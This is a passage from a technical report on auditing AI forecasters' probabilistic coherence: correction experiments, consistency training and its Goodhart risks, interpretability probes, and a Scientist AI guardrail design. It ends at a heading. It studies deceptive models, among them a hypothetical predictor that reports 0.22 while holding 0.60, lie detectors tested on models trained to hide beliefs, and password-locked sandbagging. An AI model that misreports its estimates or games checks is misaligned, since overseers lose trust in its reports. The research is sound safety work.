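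They tested the system with GPT-4o-mini as the base forecaster. The table shows average logarithmic scores on the news questions after four rounds of correction. Lower scores are better.

| Check | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
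| Implication | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conjunction | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Disjunction | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Conjunction with disjunction | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Split disjunction | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chain rule | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
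| Total probability | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| **Brier score** | **0.185** | **0.201** | **0.175** | **0.202** | **0.173** |

Every correction improved the check it used. Correcting by negation reduced the share of failed negation pairs from 43% to 9%. An auditor who tested only negation would have reported a large improvement, but the correction also made five other checks worse and the forecasts less accurate.

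Part of the damage may come from a pull towards 50%, since a constant 50% fails the split disjunction, conditional probability and chain rule checks. But that can't explain why conjunction failures rose from 20% to 65%. The model may have misread some negations. Suppose it gives A 0.3, B 0.4, and "A and B" 0.2, but reads the negation "not both" as "neither" and gives it 0.5. The correction then raises "A and B" to 0.33, above the probability of A.

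The total probability correction, which used a new related question in each round, improved the scores on all ten checks and the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues still see no clear evidence that it works in general. Each round adds the model's forecasts about another event, so the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from coherence. They suggest comparing the method with a model that reasons about the same related questions before it answers.

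Using all ten checks would take 49 language model calls per question. Each extra level of recursion multiplies that number by 49, so four levels would take about 5.8 million calls. The researchers estimate that, with GPT-4o-mini, one level would cost about $0.02 per question and four would cost about $2,500, so they tested only a few combinations.

### Asking related questions together

The operator can also have the software send each question with its complement in the same request, which made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent in the stock-return experiment. The next audit must then use the same procedure, and passing it won't show that answers given to different users about overlapping events are coherent with each other. If one user asks about rain in Boston and another about rain in Boston or New York, the software sends each question with its own complement, so the predictor could still give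 the first event a higher probability than the second.

### Proposals for training

Language models usually learn from one question and answer at a time, so their training never directly compares answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should add such comparisons. They describe three ways to do it:

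- **A hard constraint** considers only versions of the model that satisfy the relation.
- **A soft penalty** subtracts points for inconsistency, with a weight that sets its importance relative to the usual training goal.
- **Posterior regularization** finds the nearest set of consistent outputs and trains the model towards it.

Andrews proposes using the maximum gap as the penalty, because it covers every relation at once. He suggests describing each problem in several wordings and having a second model look for problems that expose more incoherence. He recommends using the penalty only alongside other training signals.

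Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, and that enforcing consistency may hurt performance on tasks where the answer should depend on context. They cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some experimental models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user. Penalizing disagreement between two answers doesn't determine which one should change, so training can change the correct answer to match the wrong one.

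### What the theorems guarantee

Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training can produce incoherence even when it works perfectly. Suppose half of a model's training texts come from an author who always asserts a claim, and half from an author who always denies it. Suppose also that the first author wrote 80% of the formal texts and the second wrote 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal prompt and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor who buys a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sells the same bet at 0.8 gains 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

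More data doesn't solve this, because the style of a text does reveal who wrote it. The two answers conflict only if the operator treats the prompts as the same question, as most users would. The theorem concerns an idealised set of texts, so it doesn't show how much incoherence in practice comes from this.

Dragonevskiy also extends the accuracy dominance theorem to incomplete lists of relations. Moving to the nearest answers that satisfy just the listed relations still lowers the total squared error in every possible case. The most accurate predictor therefore has no incoherence to penalise, so it is optimal for both training goals. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

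### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. One group of runs trained the model only to answer factual questions. Another group added a penalty equal to a bettor's guaranteed profit on two kinds of pairs: a statement and its negation, and the same statement in two formats (Russian yes/no and English true/false).

The penalty almost eliminated negation errors, but two of the four runs collapsed to chance accuracy on questions that required chaining several comparisons. Some of their answers to these questions were 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with one another but wrong.

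A second experiment added a squared-error term for statements whose truth was known. The table combines the two experiments with a later one that used the squared-error term without the penalty.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts and squared error | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation gap (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
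| Correct on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | not reported | 85% |
| Correct on chained comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | not reported | 91% |

With all three terms, eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The squared-error term may not account for all of this stability, because the second experiment also kept the best version from each run instead of the last. The comparison without the penalty is more informative, because squared error alone reduced the negation gap by more than half but didn't help with the two formats. The improvement on the formats therefore came from the penalty.

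The same settings were less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed on factual questions and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Lowering the weight of the penalty or raising the weight of the squared-error term prevented the collapse, but each setting was tested in only two runs. The work has had no outside peer review, and its test questions came from the same templates as its training questions.

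Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and others in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the reward didn't include consistency. He also cites Kim and others, who reduced one kind of incoherence by penalising it directly, and Qiu and others, who trained models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions.

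### When a check becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues raise this concern about training on their checks. The argument has five steps:

1. Passing a check is evidence of accuracy only if accurate predictors pass it more often than inaccurate ones.
2. Among models that nobody has trained on the checks, this seems to be true of some checks, especially those on conditional probability.
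3. Training on a check rewards any change that lowers the penalty.
4. Some of these changes don't make the forecasts better. A model can give the same constant to every paraphrase, or learn to answer one minus its first answer when it sees a particular phrase.
5. Training can therefore help inaccurate predictors pass, which makes a pass weaker evidence of accuracy.

Suppose that, before training, 80% of accurate predictors and 20% of inaccurate ones pass the coherence check. If we initially think a predictor is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, a pass raises the chance that it is accurate from 50% to 80%. If 99% of accurate predictors and 90% of inaccurate ones pass after training, a pass raises it only to about 52%.

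The collapsed runs are direct evidence for the fourth step. Dragonevskiy found a similar pattern without training on the checks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median gap of 0.0001 on the main set of questions, but nearly all its probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. Such probabilities can satisfy many relations without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

Using many different checks makes such shortcuts harder. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would need a consistent picture of the world to pass a wide variety of checks. But a consistent picture can still be wrong, as with the earlier predictor that swaps rain and dry weather.

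Training weakens only this indirect evidence. It doesn't change what a pass or a failure proves about the tested answers themselves.

### Tests kept out of training

An operator who trains a predictor to be coherent can keep several kinds of tests out of training, each of which exposes different faults. These tests can cover relations that the training never used, new questions and wordings, and questions whose outcomes are now known.

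| Fault | New relations | New wordings | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% to everything | Detect it if they include conditional probability | Miss it | Detect it |
| Handles negation only in the trained phrase | May miss it | Detect it | May miss it |
| Consistently mistakes rain for dry weather and dry weather for rain | Miss it | Miss it | Detect it |

Dragonevskiy tested the model on relations it was not trained on and found that some of the coherence carried over, but not to every relation. One test was transitivity: if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, then the first is higher than the third. Training on pairs with all three loss terms reduced the average gap on these untrained triples from 0.0036 to 0.0015. In the first experiment, which lacked the squared-error term, the conjunction gap hardly changed, going from 0.070 before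 training to 0.069 after.

Testing a model on new wordings shows whether it has learned to react only to a particular phrase. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy used the penalty to train Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on negations that began "it is not the case that", then tested it on "it is false that" (both in Russian). Most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase. The median gap was almost exactly zero for the trained phrase and 0.0052 for the new one, compared with 0.126 for models trained without the penalty.

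Of these tests, only comparing predictions with known outcomes can expose a predictor that is coherent but wrong. *JevBench* (2026), a coherence benchmark for models that return probabilities, includes a reference model that gives every option the same probability. This reference model scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, and making another model's probabilities more even moves its coherence score towards that number. But the reference model's Brier score is 0.602, worse than the tested models' scores, which range from 0.145 to 0.541. Making an overconfident model's probabilities moderately more even can improve its Brier score, but evening them out too much makes it worse. The two scores together can therefore distinguish better calibration from uninformative answers.

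The outcomes must also occur after the model's training data ends. For forecasts about 2040, the operator can score only nearer events and has to assume that the results also apply to 2040.

A test is no longer separate from training once its results influence training. Dragonevskiy chose which version to keep from each run partly by its negation and cross-format errors on a set of validation questions, so the model was also selected for doing well on those questions. The operator should therefore set aside the final tests before training starts and run them once, on the finished model. The audit report should list every relation, template and question set used to train the model or choose between versions. If the model fails and the operator retrains it in response, the next audit needs a new set of tests.

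## Testing outputs compared with examining internal mechanisms

An output audit uses only a predictor's answers, while an internal examination uses its weights, its training process or its activations (the numbers a neural network computes while processing a text). The two methods support different claims because very different computations can produce the same answers.

### Answers, functions and processes

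A claim about a predictor can be about the answers an auditor collected, every answer the predictor could give, or the process that produces those answers.

| Object | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | These 14 answers are within 0.02 of coherent | The answers and the relations between the questions |
| Input-output function | The predictor is coherent on every question and prompt it accepts | A test of every input, or a proof from the weights and code |
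| Process | The predictor derives its answers from a single model of the world | Measurements inside the network, and experiments that change what was measured |

Coherent samples don't prove that the whole function is coherent, since Emerson's constructed predictor can have a fault at just one of 2⁵⁰ inputs. The proof isn't easy even with the complete network. If the predictor can also run programs, a general method of proof may not exist. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

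The same reasoning applies to coherence. Suppose a predictor runs a fixed program for n steps when it receives question pair number n. If the program has finished by then, the predictor assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 to an event and its negation; otherwise it assigns 0.7 and 0.3. This predictor is coherent on every pair exactly when the program never finishes. Real systems have limited memory and running time, which makes such questions decidable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that the safety problem they study remains PSPACE-complete under such limits.

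Even a proof about a predictor's outputs for every possible input would not show how it computes them. For example, a calculator that multiplies and a stored table of every product give the same results. Knowing part of how a predictor works doesn't establish what it will output either, because a predictor with a coherent model of the world can still misinterpret a question or output the wrong answer.

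### Three predictors with the same answers

Three imaginary predictors estimate whether a storm will hit a port next month and whether the port will close. All of them give the same coherent answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| P(storm) | 0.20 |
| P(closure given storm) | 0.70 |
| P(closure given no storm) | 0.10 |
| P(closure) | 0.22 |
| P(no closure) | 0.78 |

They arrive at these answers differently:

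- The direct predictor stores a weight for each of the four atoms: 0.14 for a storm with a closure, 0.06 for a storm alone, 0.08 for a closure alone and 0.72 for neither. It computes every answer from these weights.
- The corrected predictor first computes 0.27 for closure and 0.83 for no closure, which add up to 1.10. Its last step replaces them with the nearest coherent pair, 0.22 and 0.78.
- The misreporting predictor represents a distribution in which closure has a probability of 0.60, but reports the answers in the table.

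An output audit finds a maximum gap of zero for all three. Scoring them against known outcomes doesn't distinguish them either, because identical answers get identical Brier scores. Their differences start to matter when something changes.

Suppose an auditor asks a new question, such as how likely the port is to close for at least three days. The direct predictor assigns part of its 0.22 probability of any closure to long closures, so its answer can't exceed 0.22. The corrected predictor's last step enforces only the relations that its developers listed. If they didn't list the rule that a long closure can't be more likely than a closure of any length, a raw value of 0.25 for a long closure reaches the user unchanged, even though it exceeds the 0.22 for any closure.

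The two predictors can respond differently when conditions change. Suppose the port builds a breakwater that lowers the chance of closure in a storm from 0.70 to 0.20. The direct predictor changes its weights, and its probability of closure falls to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. The corrected predictor computes each raw value separately, so its value for closure might fall by the right amount, from 0.27 to 0.17, while its value for no closure stays at 0.83. These values already add up to 1, so the last step doesn't change them, and the user gets 0.17 instead of 0.12. A negation check would miss this error, but a total probability check would detect it.

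If training rewarded the misreporting predictor for forecasts that the port's operator liked, the predictor might report 0.22 to the operator and 0.60 to an insurer. An auditor could expose this by asking the same questions in both roles. If the predictor reports 0.22 to everyone, no coherence check on its outputs will reveal its 0.60 estimate. Outcomes at many similar ports could show that the reports are too low, but not that the predictor had a better estimate.

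*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models trained to imitate an assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Incorrect beliefs can lead to the same choices as correct ones, so the researchers also looked for the assistant's beliefs in the models' activations. The beliefs they decoded were consistent with the assistant's.

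How a predictor produces its answers matters less to a user who needs only the kinds of answer that were tested, under the same conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internals, for example when its uncertainty estimates are robust and reliable.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

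Researchers can apply consistency checks to a model's internal activations as well as its answers. They use a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations for a text and returns an estimate, such as the probability that the text is true. Most probes learn from examples that people have labelled. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues replaced the labels with a consistency requirement. They argued that a network's representation of truth must satisfy logical relations that few of its other features are likely to satisfy.

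Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that multiplies the activations by a set of weights, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.
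4. Choose the weights that minimise the average loss over all questions.

If p and q are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true, the loss for one question is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is a negation check that equals zero when p and q add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, since a probe that gave 0.5 to every text would make the first term zero without having learned anything.

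| p and q | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the third row shows, CCS differs from a coherence audit because it scores the incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.2 better than the coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3, whose probabilities are further from 0 and 1. The method therefore suits questions with settled answers better than forecasts.

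Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews and questions about short passages. They excluded one model from the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to contain equal numbers of each label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points instead of 6.1.

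A further test more closely resembled the case of the misreporting predictor. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result suggested that a probe could recover correct answers that a model's outputs no longer gave.

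### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish a probe for knowledge from a probe for an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could give p = 1 and q = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it has an odd number. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe contains no information about the answers.

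A second theorem shows that for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that sorts them that way. These theorems don't prove that CCS will find such probes, or that they can take the simple form in step 3. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice and compared it with methods that ignore consistency, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most.

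In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) probes on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

The next experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the label at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her opinion.

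In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text to be classified. Earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while PCA mostly gave the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that the consistency term contributed little to CCS's original success. Even without added distractions, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions depended on the wording of the prompt, and there is no principled way to choose the wording that best reveals what a model knows.

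Adding more relations to the loss would rule out some arbitrary features, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate knowledge. A language model that predicts text by different authors benefits from representing what those authors believe, and another person's beliefs can be just as coherent as the model's own. Output audits have a similar problem, because every probability distribution passes, however inaccurate.

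Later results are similar. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that adding a feature related to sycophancy to a set of mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation and grammatical tense had smaller effects. On a set of political statements, most methods' labels matched the speakers' political leanings better than they matched the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

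### Coherence among probed beliefs

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how coherent the probabilities from probes are. The study tested 12 open-weight models, released between February 2024 and March 2025, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The probes learned from labelled examples and gave each statement a probability of being true, of being false and of being neither. The "neither" category covered statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.

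The researchers wanted to know whether a model still holds a belief given its other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. To measure this, they probed sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a statement the model believes and x is one it does not reject. P's stability is the share of such x for which the probe's support for P stays above a threshold.

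For each pair, they also tested whether a single distribution could produce the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly in any combination of model and subject, but the failures were typically small. Making the probabilities coherent typically required adjusting each one by 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. These figures are medians across models of a root-mean-square distance, so they aren't directly comparable with the maximum gaps in an output audit.

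The test itself partly explains the low pass rate. In the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues used, "Given x, P" has the same value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. The probability that the conditional is neither must therefore be at least the probability that x is false, and can exceed it by no more than the probability that P is neither. If the probe gives "P is neither" a probability of 0.01, the allowed range is only 0.01 wide, and a small error in the probe breaks the rule.

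This logic also differs from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose P is true with probability 0.9 and, independently, x is false with probability 0.3. The ordinary probability of P given x is 0.9. But a probe that gives "Given x, P" a 0.9 chance of being true leaves at most 0.1 for "neither", and the three-valued logic requires at least 0.3, the probability that x is false. The 0.21% therefore doesn't mean that the models contradict themselves 99.79% of the time. Incoherence can come from the model, the probe or the choice of logic. One of the simpler probes in the study showed larger departures from coherence on the same models.

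The researchers therefore describe the probed values as estimates of support, not direct observations of a model's beliefs. The estimates did have some connection with behaviour. When a user repeatedly challenged the models, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. High stability also isn't always desirable, because a model can hold a false belief despite every objection.

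### Whether stated probabilities express beliefs

People can test one another's beliefs by offering bets. If someone prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows, they probably think rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this doesn't carry over to language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. They therefore recommend looking for beliefs inside the network, and propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like:

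| Criterion | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about facts the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth in the test data, such as "most Westerners believe this" |
| Coherence | It obeys the probability axioms, survives rewording and covers compound sentences | Many other features are coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | It says nothing about whether the model uses the representation |
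| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Its effect depends on the model's goals, which may be unknown |

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein showed why more than one is needed when they tested earlier probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the set also included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

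In the port example, the direct predictor's stated 0.22 comes from a representation that could meet all four criteria. The misreporting predictor might also have such a representation, but with a value of 0.60, so the stated 0.22 would not express it. The corrected predictor is harder to classify because its raw values influence its answers but are incoherent, and its coherent values appear only in the last step. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, no single number counts as what this predictor believes.

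Their doubts about behavioural evidence partly reflect the language models of 2024, which mostly produced short texts. Franco and Gershenson describe current agents that write and run code, browse the web and send messages, which gives researchers more behaviour to interpret. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's belief as a latent variable and infers it from many of the model's responses about the same case. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the responses, but it was a much poorer summary for weak models.

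This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability tends to fit the rest of its behaviour. But the belief is still inferred from outputs, so if the misreporting predictor made every decision as though closure had a probability of 0.22, an auditor using this method would infer 0.22 as well. An auditor can still report whether stated probabilities are coherent without deciding whether they express beliefs.

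### The limits of internal evidence

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers have studied this with hidden Markov models, artificial processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the ideal predictor tracks the probability of each. Researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly, so they know what a probe should find and how altering it should change the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that probes on a small network trained on Mess3 can decode the probabilities well and still rely on features that fail when researchers intervene on them.

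A probe may also be unable to tell which of two quantities a network represents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that ordinary language models reading data from processes with hidden states represent the probabilities of those states. Alternatively, the models could represent only their prediction of the next symbol. The researchers could compare the two explanations for most of the processes they tested, but in Mess3 each quantity is a linear function of the other, so a linear probe cannot distinguish them.

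A detector that works on one kind of misreporting may not work on another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One model, for example, had learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning stated the assumption, so the researchers could confirm it. Three detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but they scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

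A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. Its advantage comes partly from the choice of test models, because Cooney and colleagues chose models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. They point out that testing a lie detector requires proof that a model believes the opposite of what it says, and getting that proof already requires some form of lie detection. The test cases can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, though they may help as one tool among several.

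Internal explanations usually cover only part of a network. A probe tests for a concept the researcher chose in advance, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. An auditor who finds a coherent representation of storms and port closures hasn't ruled out that another part of the network changes the answer for certain users.

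Formal verification could cover the whole network in principle, but it needs a precise specification. One precise specification is that P(A) + P(not A) differs from 1 by at most 0.02 for every pair in a fixed list of question pairs. Specifying that the predictor reports what it represents would first require defining which activations count as the representation and how to convert them into a probability. Franco and Gershenson leave a similar gap in their definitions. They assume that someone has already identified a dangerous program, because deciding what counts as dangerous is both an ethical and a technical question.

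### What each method can reach

Auditors can test a model's outputs without a theory of how its network works. Andrews and Sarkar gave open-weight and closed-weight models the same prompts, and Li and colleagues audited Jev without knowing its design. A Dutch book against 14 answers is valid regardless of what produced them, and a sceptical reader can confirm it with arithmetic. A probe's result, by contrast, depends on the layer, the training examples and how the researcher scaled the activations.

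Examining a model's internals can reveal abilities that its sampled answers don't show. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that shows a suspect one true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for signs of recognition. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations for each option. He then calculated the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect options, using questions the model had answered correctly. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest in the direction of this difference is the one the model represents as correct. If the model gives a different answer, it may be withholding the one it represents as correct.

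Across eight models told to answer wrongly, this method identified the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models could not answer, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, where guessing would score 0.25. It also worked on a model that answered certain questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. An auditor who tested outputs without the password would see only wrong answers to those questions, and could not easily tell whether the model was hiding the right ones or lacked them.

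To test whether the models use this direction, Dingeto added it to the activations for a wrong option. One model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions. The direction therefore affects the answer, but at the strength he used, it usually didn't determine it. Dingeto acknowledges that a developer can train a model to defeat the method. He also extended the method to open-ended questions by using answers sampled from the model as the options. Both versions identify an answer rather than a probability, so his results don't show that a probe could recover a hidden probability such as 0.60.

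### Combining the two

Internal and external evidence together can be more informative than either alone. Dingeto measured how well detectors distinguish answers a model is hiding from answers it doesn't know. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random hidden answer above a random unknown one. For the model with the password, the score was 0.892 using activations, 0.845 using behaviour and 0.929 using both. For a model whose developers had disrupted its activations on certain topics, the scores were 0.848, 0.860 and 0.899, in the same order.

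A combined audit can begin with the outputs, since users rely on these. The auditor then applies a probe to the predictor's internal states on the same questions and compares the results. Before doing so, the auditor needs to test the probe on subjects and kinds of misreporting absent from its training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes such a test, training probes on one kind of lie and scoring them on others. The training labels shouldn't be the predictor's own stated probabilities, because a probe trained on those would match them automatically.

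| Stated answers | Probed values | Possible explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Coherent and similar | One representation produces the answers, or the probe has found a close correlate | Change the representation and see whether the answers follow |
| Coherent | Incoherent | A late step corrects the answers, or the probe is noisy | Ask about relations that a correction might not cover |
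| Incoherent | Coherent | The wording or the readout adds the error | Try other wordings and readouts |
| Coherent | Coherent but different | The predictor misreports, or the probe reads something else | Score both sets of values on known outcomes |

The last row describes the misreporting predictor, which states 0.22 but has an internal probability of 0.60. But a probe could also return 0.60 for an honest predictor, for example if the probe picks up the model's representation of what local newspapers expect. The probe would then be detecting someone else's opinion, as in the Alice example.

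Known outcomes can help separate these explanations. If the probe's values are clearly more accurate than the stated ones on similar ports, the activations contain useful information missing from the reports. That would justify looking for the cause, which might be deliberate misreporting or just a poor final step. The auditor can also ask questions whose answers a hidden estimate would influence indirectly. Cooney and colleagues' model denied knowing its user's gender, but used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French. Similarly, a predictor might report a 0.22 chance of closure and then advise a shipping company to book another port. This is evidence of a hidden estimate if the advice makes sense only at a much higher probability.

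If the probe's values are less accurate than the predictor's stated probabilities, and changing the representation the probe reads doesn't change the predictor's answers, the probe has probably found only a correlate of the probabilities the predictor uses. The disagreement is then a reason to discard the probe, but not to distrust the predictor.

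## Coherence checks in a safety argument

A developer can put a guardrail in front of an AI system that runs commands, sends messages or controls equipment without a person approving each step. Before each action, a predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they let harmful actions through, while overestimates cause delays. These estimates are hard to test against outcomes, because blocked actions never happen and serious harms are rare. Coherence checks don't need outcomes, so they are an obvious candidate for evidence that the guardrail is safe to rely on.

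### How the guardrail decides

LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, proposes a predictor for this role called Scientist AI. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the system has the predictor estimate the chance that doing so would cause a harm on its designers' list. This second estimate is 30%, so the system withholds the first.

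The full rule compares two probabilities of harm: p₁ if the system releases the answer, and p₀ if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer when the increase in log-odds,

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

reaches a fixed threshold. If the release raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the increase is 2.3, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.9 percentage points. The rule can therefore catch an answer that multiplies a small risk.

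The rule also tolerates a predictor that understates both probabilities by the same factor. If the correct probabilities are 3% and 1% but the predictor reports 0.3% and 0.1%, the increase is still about 1.1. A harmful answer can get past the guardrail only if the predictor understates the difference that the answer makes.

### The design of Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor designed to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The prior covers a very broad range of causal explanations of the world and gives simpler ones more weight. The posterior reweights these explanations by how well each explains a fixed dataset. For example, if two explanations of an outbreak start out equally likely and the data are three times as probable under the first, the first ends up with a probability of 75%.

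The dataset records measurements and proven theorems as facts. It records almost everything else as something somebody said, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". Whether the claim is true is a latent variable, whose probability the predictor has to estimate. Bengio and colleagues intend this to teach the predictor what is true instead of what people tend to say.

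The predictor can answer a question in two ways. It can give a probability directly, or it can average over possible explanations. For the averaging, a second model called the Explainer proposes relevant latent statements, such as "the valve is faulty". The predictor supplies the probability of each statement and the probability of harm in each case, and the system combines them by the law of total probability:

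P(harm) = P(faulty) × P(harm given faulty) + P(not faulty) × P(harm given not faulty).

If the predictor matches the posterior, its direct answer and the average agree. Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be less reliable and possibly incoherent, and they use averaging partly to correct this. Their training objective reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, so it penalises disagreement between the direct answer and the average.

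They also require consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who has to predict his own team's result and can make himself right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor that learned from the outcomes of its own published forecasts could similarly learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Scientist AI instead learns from a dataset that its answers cannot affect. It can still predict what would happen if the system released a certain answer, as the guardrail requires.

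### The safety theorem

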